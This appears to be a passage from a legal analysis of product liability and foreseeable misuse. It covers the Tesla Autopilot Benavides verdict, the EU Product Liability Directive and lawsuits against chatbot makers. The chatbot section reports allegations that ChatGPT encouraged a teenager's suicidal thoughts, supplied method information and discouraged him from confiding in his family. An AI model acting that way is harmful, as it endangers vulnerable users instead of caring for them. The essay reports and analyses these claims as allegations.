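In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argued more broadly that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless consumers can misuse it. They warned that large verdicts will discourage makers from adding safety features at all, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause new crashes when the car reacts to something harmless.

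These arguments are persuasive against the claim that the car should have braked. They are weaker against the claim that the maker should have restricted the feature to certain roads or used a longer lockout, since neither needed a breakthrough in sensors. A maker worried about liability could also keep the feature and limit where it works, as Cadillac did.

Tesla pointed out that McGee had his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. This suggests that he was driving, but also that the car treated a hand on the wheel as evidence of attention while his eyes were on the floor.

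Causation remains the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. A driver who has to steer has more reason to look up, and the Volvo and Tesla field studies suggest that people become less attentive as they get used to assistance. But neither study shows what a particular driver would have done in a different car. Florida law required the plaintiffs to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause, though it did not have to be the only one.

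### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. This brought the total to about $243 million. In a Florida case about a car's design, punitive damages require "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Kuntz (2025), a Florida appeal judge, had rejected a punitive damages claim over another fatal Autopilot crash that February. Bloom let the jury consider them in *Benavides* because she saw fuller evidence that Tesla had known of the danger and could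 have reduced it. Tesla maintains that the evidence in the two cases is materially identical.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek, which is openly critical of the company, reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that they asked the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they asked it to remove the punitive damages or cap them at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million, but it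 would not change the finding that Tesla was 33% responsible.

Florida's legislature could also change the rules. A bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

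McGee's light press left Autopilot at least partly engaged, so the plaintiffs could argue about what it should have done next. In Katy, the driver's command had replaced the system's, which gives Tesla a much stronger argument that Autopilot did not cause the crash.

The finding does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. People sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and a maker can readily predict this. The manual for McGee's 2019 car described a function that reduced acceleration if the car detected an object directly ahead. If the Katy driver made this mistake, an engineer would ask whether the car had a similar function and whether it could have helped. The misuse would then be direct, but the weakness would be in how the car handled the pedal, not in Autopilot's steering.

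A driver who meant to hit the house would be committing abuse. A deliberate crash and an accidental one could look the same in the car's records, because a pedal sensor measures only pressure.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

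Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". Under the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. The AI Act's definition, by contrast, does not depend on whether the behaviour was reasonable. A driver glancing at a dropped phone probably fits the preamble's description, but one who reaches for it for several seconds at 62 mph may not.

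The preamble also states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a maker cannot escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and makers remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control. An update to the fracture software that made errors on ribs more common could therefore lead to liability even if the original version was safe.

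Under the directive, a maker's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's conduct together cause an injury. A court may reduce or remove that liability if the injured person was at fault. On the jury's findings in *Benavides*, Tesla would therefore owe the bystanders full compensation instead of 33%, though it might recover part of that from the driver under national law. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, and awards for pain and suffering depend on national law.

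### The chatbot cases

US law is less clear on whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas expressed in its output. The ruling came at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

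In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and pleaded that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. It pointed to terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The parents' complaint and OpenAI's answer contain allegations rather than findings.

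The claim that such use was unforeseeable looks weak. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its about 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came after Raine's death, so it does not prove what OpenAI knew beforehand, but distressed teenagers are an unsurprising group of users. California's standard jury instructions allow misuse as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably foresee it.

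Such conversations also do not become abuse merely because the terms prohibit them. A person in crisis who asks a chatbot about suicide is not acting in bad faith in the sense of the 2021 European scheme. OpenAI's stronger argument is again about causation. It pleaded that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answers made a substantial difference.

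In 2026, OpenAI filed a motion in the case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Like a complaint, a motion presents one side's position and does not establish what happened.

Using a chatbot to prepare a shooting is plainly abuse, but it can still be foreseeable. American courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the defendant had a duty to guard against that kind of crime. Unlike the maker of a kitchen knife, a chatbot's developer may be able to detect what a particular user intends if the user writes it down. For example, asking when a building is busiest is harmless by itself, but not after the user has described a plan to attack the people inside. What the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented therefore depends on the whole conversation.

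Another suit, filed in October 2026, concerns a schedule for tapering a medication (reducing the dose in steps). Asking for such a schedule is the most predictable of the three kinds of use and the hardest to call abuse. It may not even be misuse if the supplier invites questions on any subject.

In such a case, the parties are more likely to dispute whether the schedule was unsafe and whether the patient followed it. Failing to tell the chatbot about another medicine could be direct misuse, because it could lead to a wrong answer. Following a wrong schedule without asking a doctor would be indirect misuse, if it was misuse at all. The chatbot might also have failed to ask about other medicines, which would be a design weakness.

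European claimants could face another obstacle. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The article had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. In its defence, a developer might compare a chatbot's answer to the article. But software that generates dangerous answers is probably better regarded as defective, because its function is to produce answers, whereas the quality of a newspaper's advice does not depend on its paper and ink. The courts have yet to settle this.

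### Whether terms of use settle the matter

Terms of use can help define a product's intended use, but they cannot make a prohibited use unforeseeable. A company that bans a use has usually thought of it, so the ban may be evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

Contract terms have a limited effect on injury claims. Under the Restatement, a disclaimer or waiver does not bar an otherwise valid claim for personal injury caused by a new product. The EU directive prevents companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. American law generally lets minors cancel most of their contracts. Some injured people, such as Benavides Leon and the victims of a shooting, never accepted the terms.

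Terms of use still matter to some extent when a jury divides responsibility. An adult who reads a clear prohibition, understands the danger and works hard to get round a safeguard deserves more of the blame than a teenager who clicked "accept". The company's share should depend partly on whether it enforced its own rule. A company that sets a minimum age but doesn't check it has failed to do so, much as a carmaker has when its manual restricts Autosteer to highways but the car allows it on Card Sound Road.
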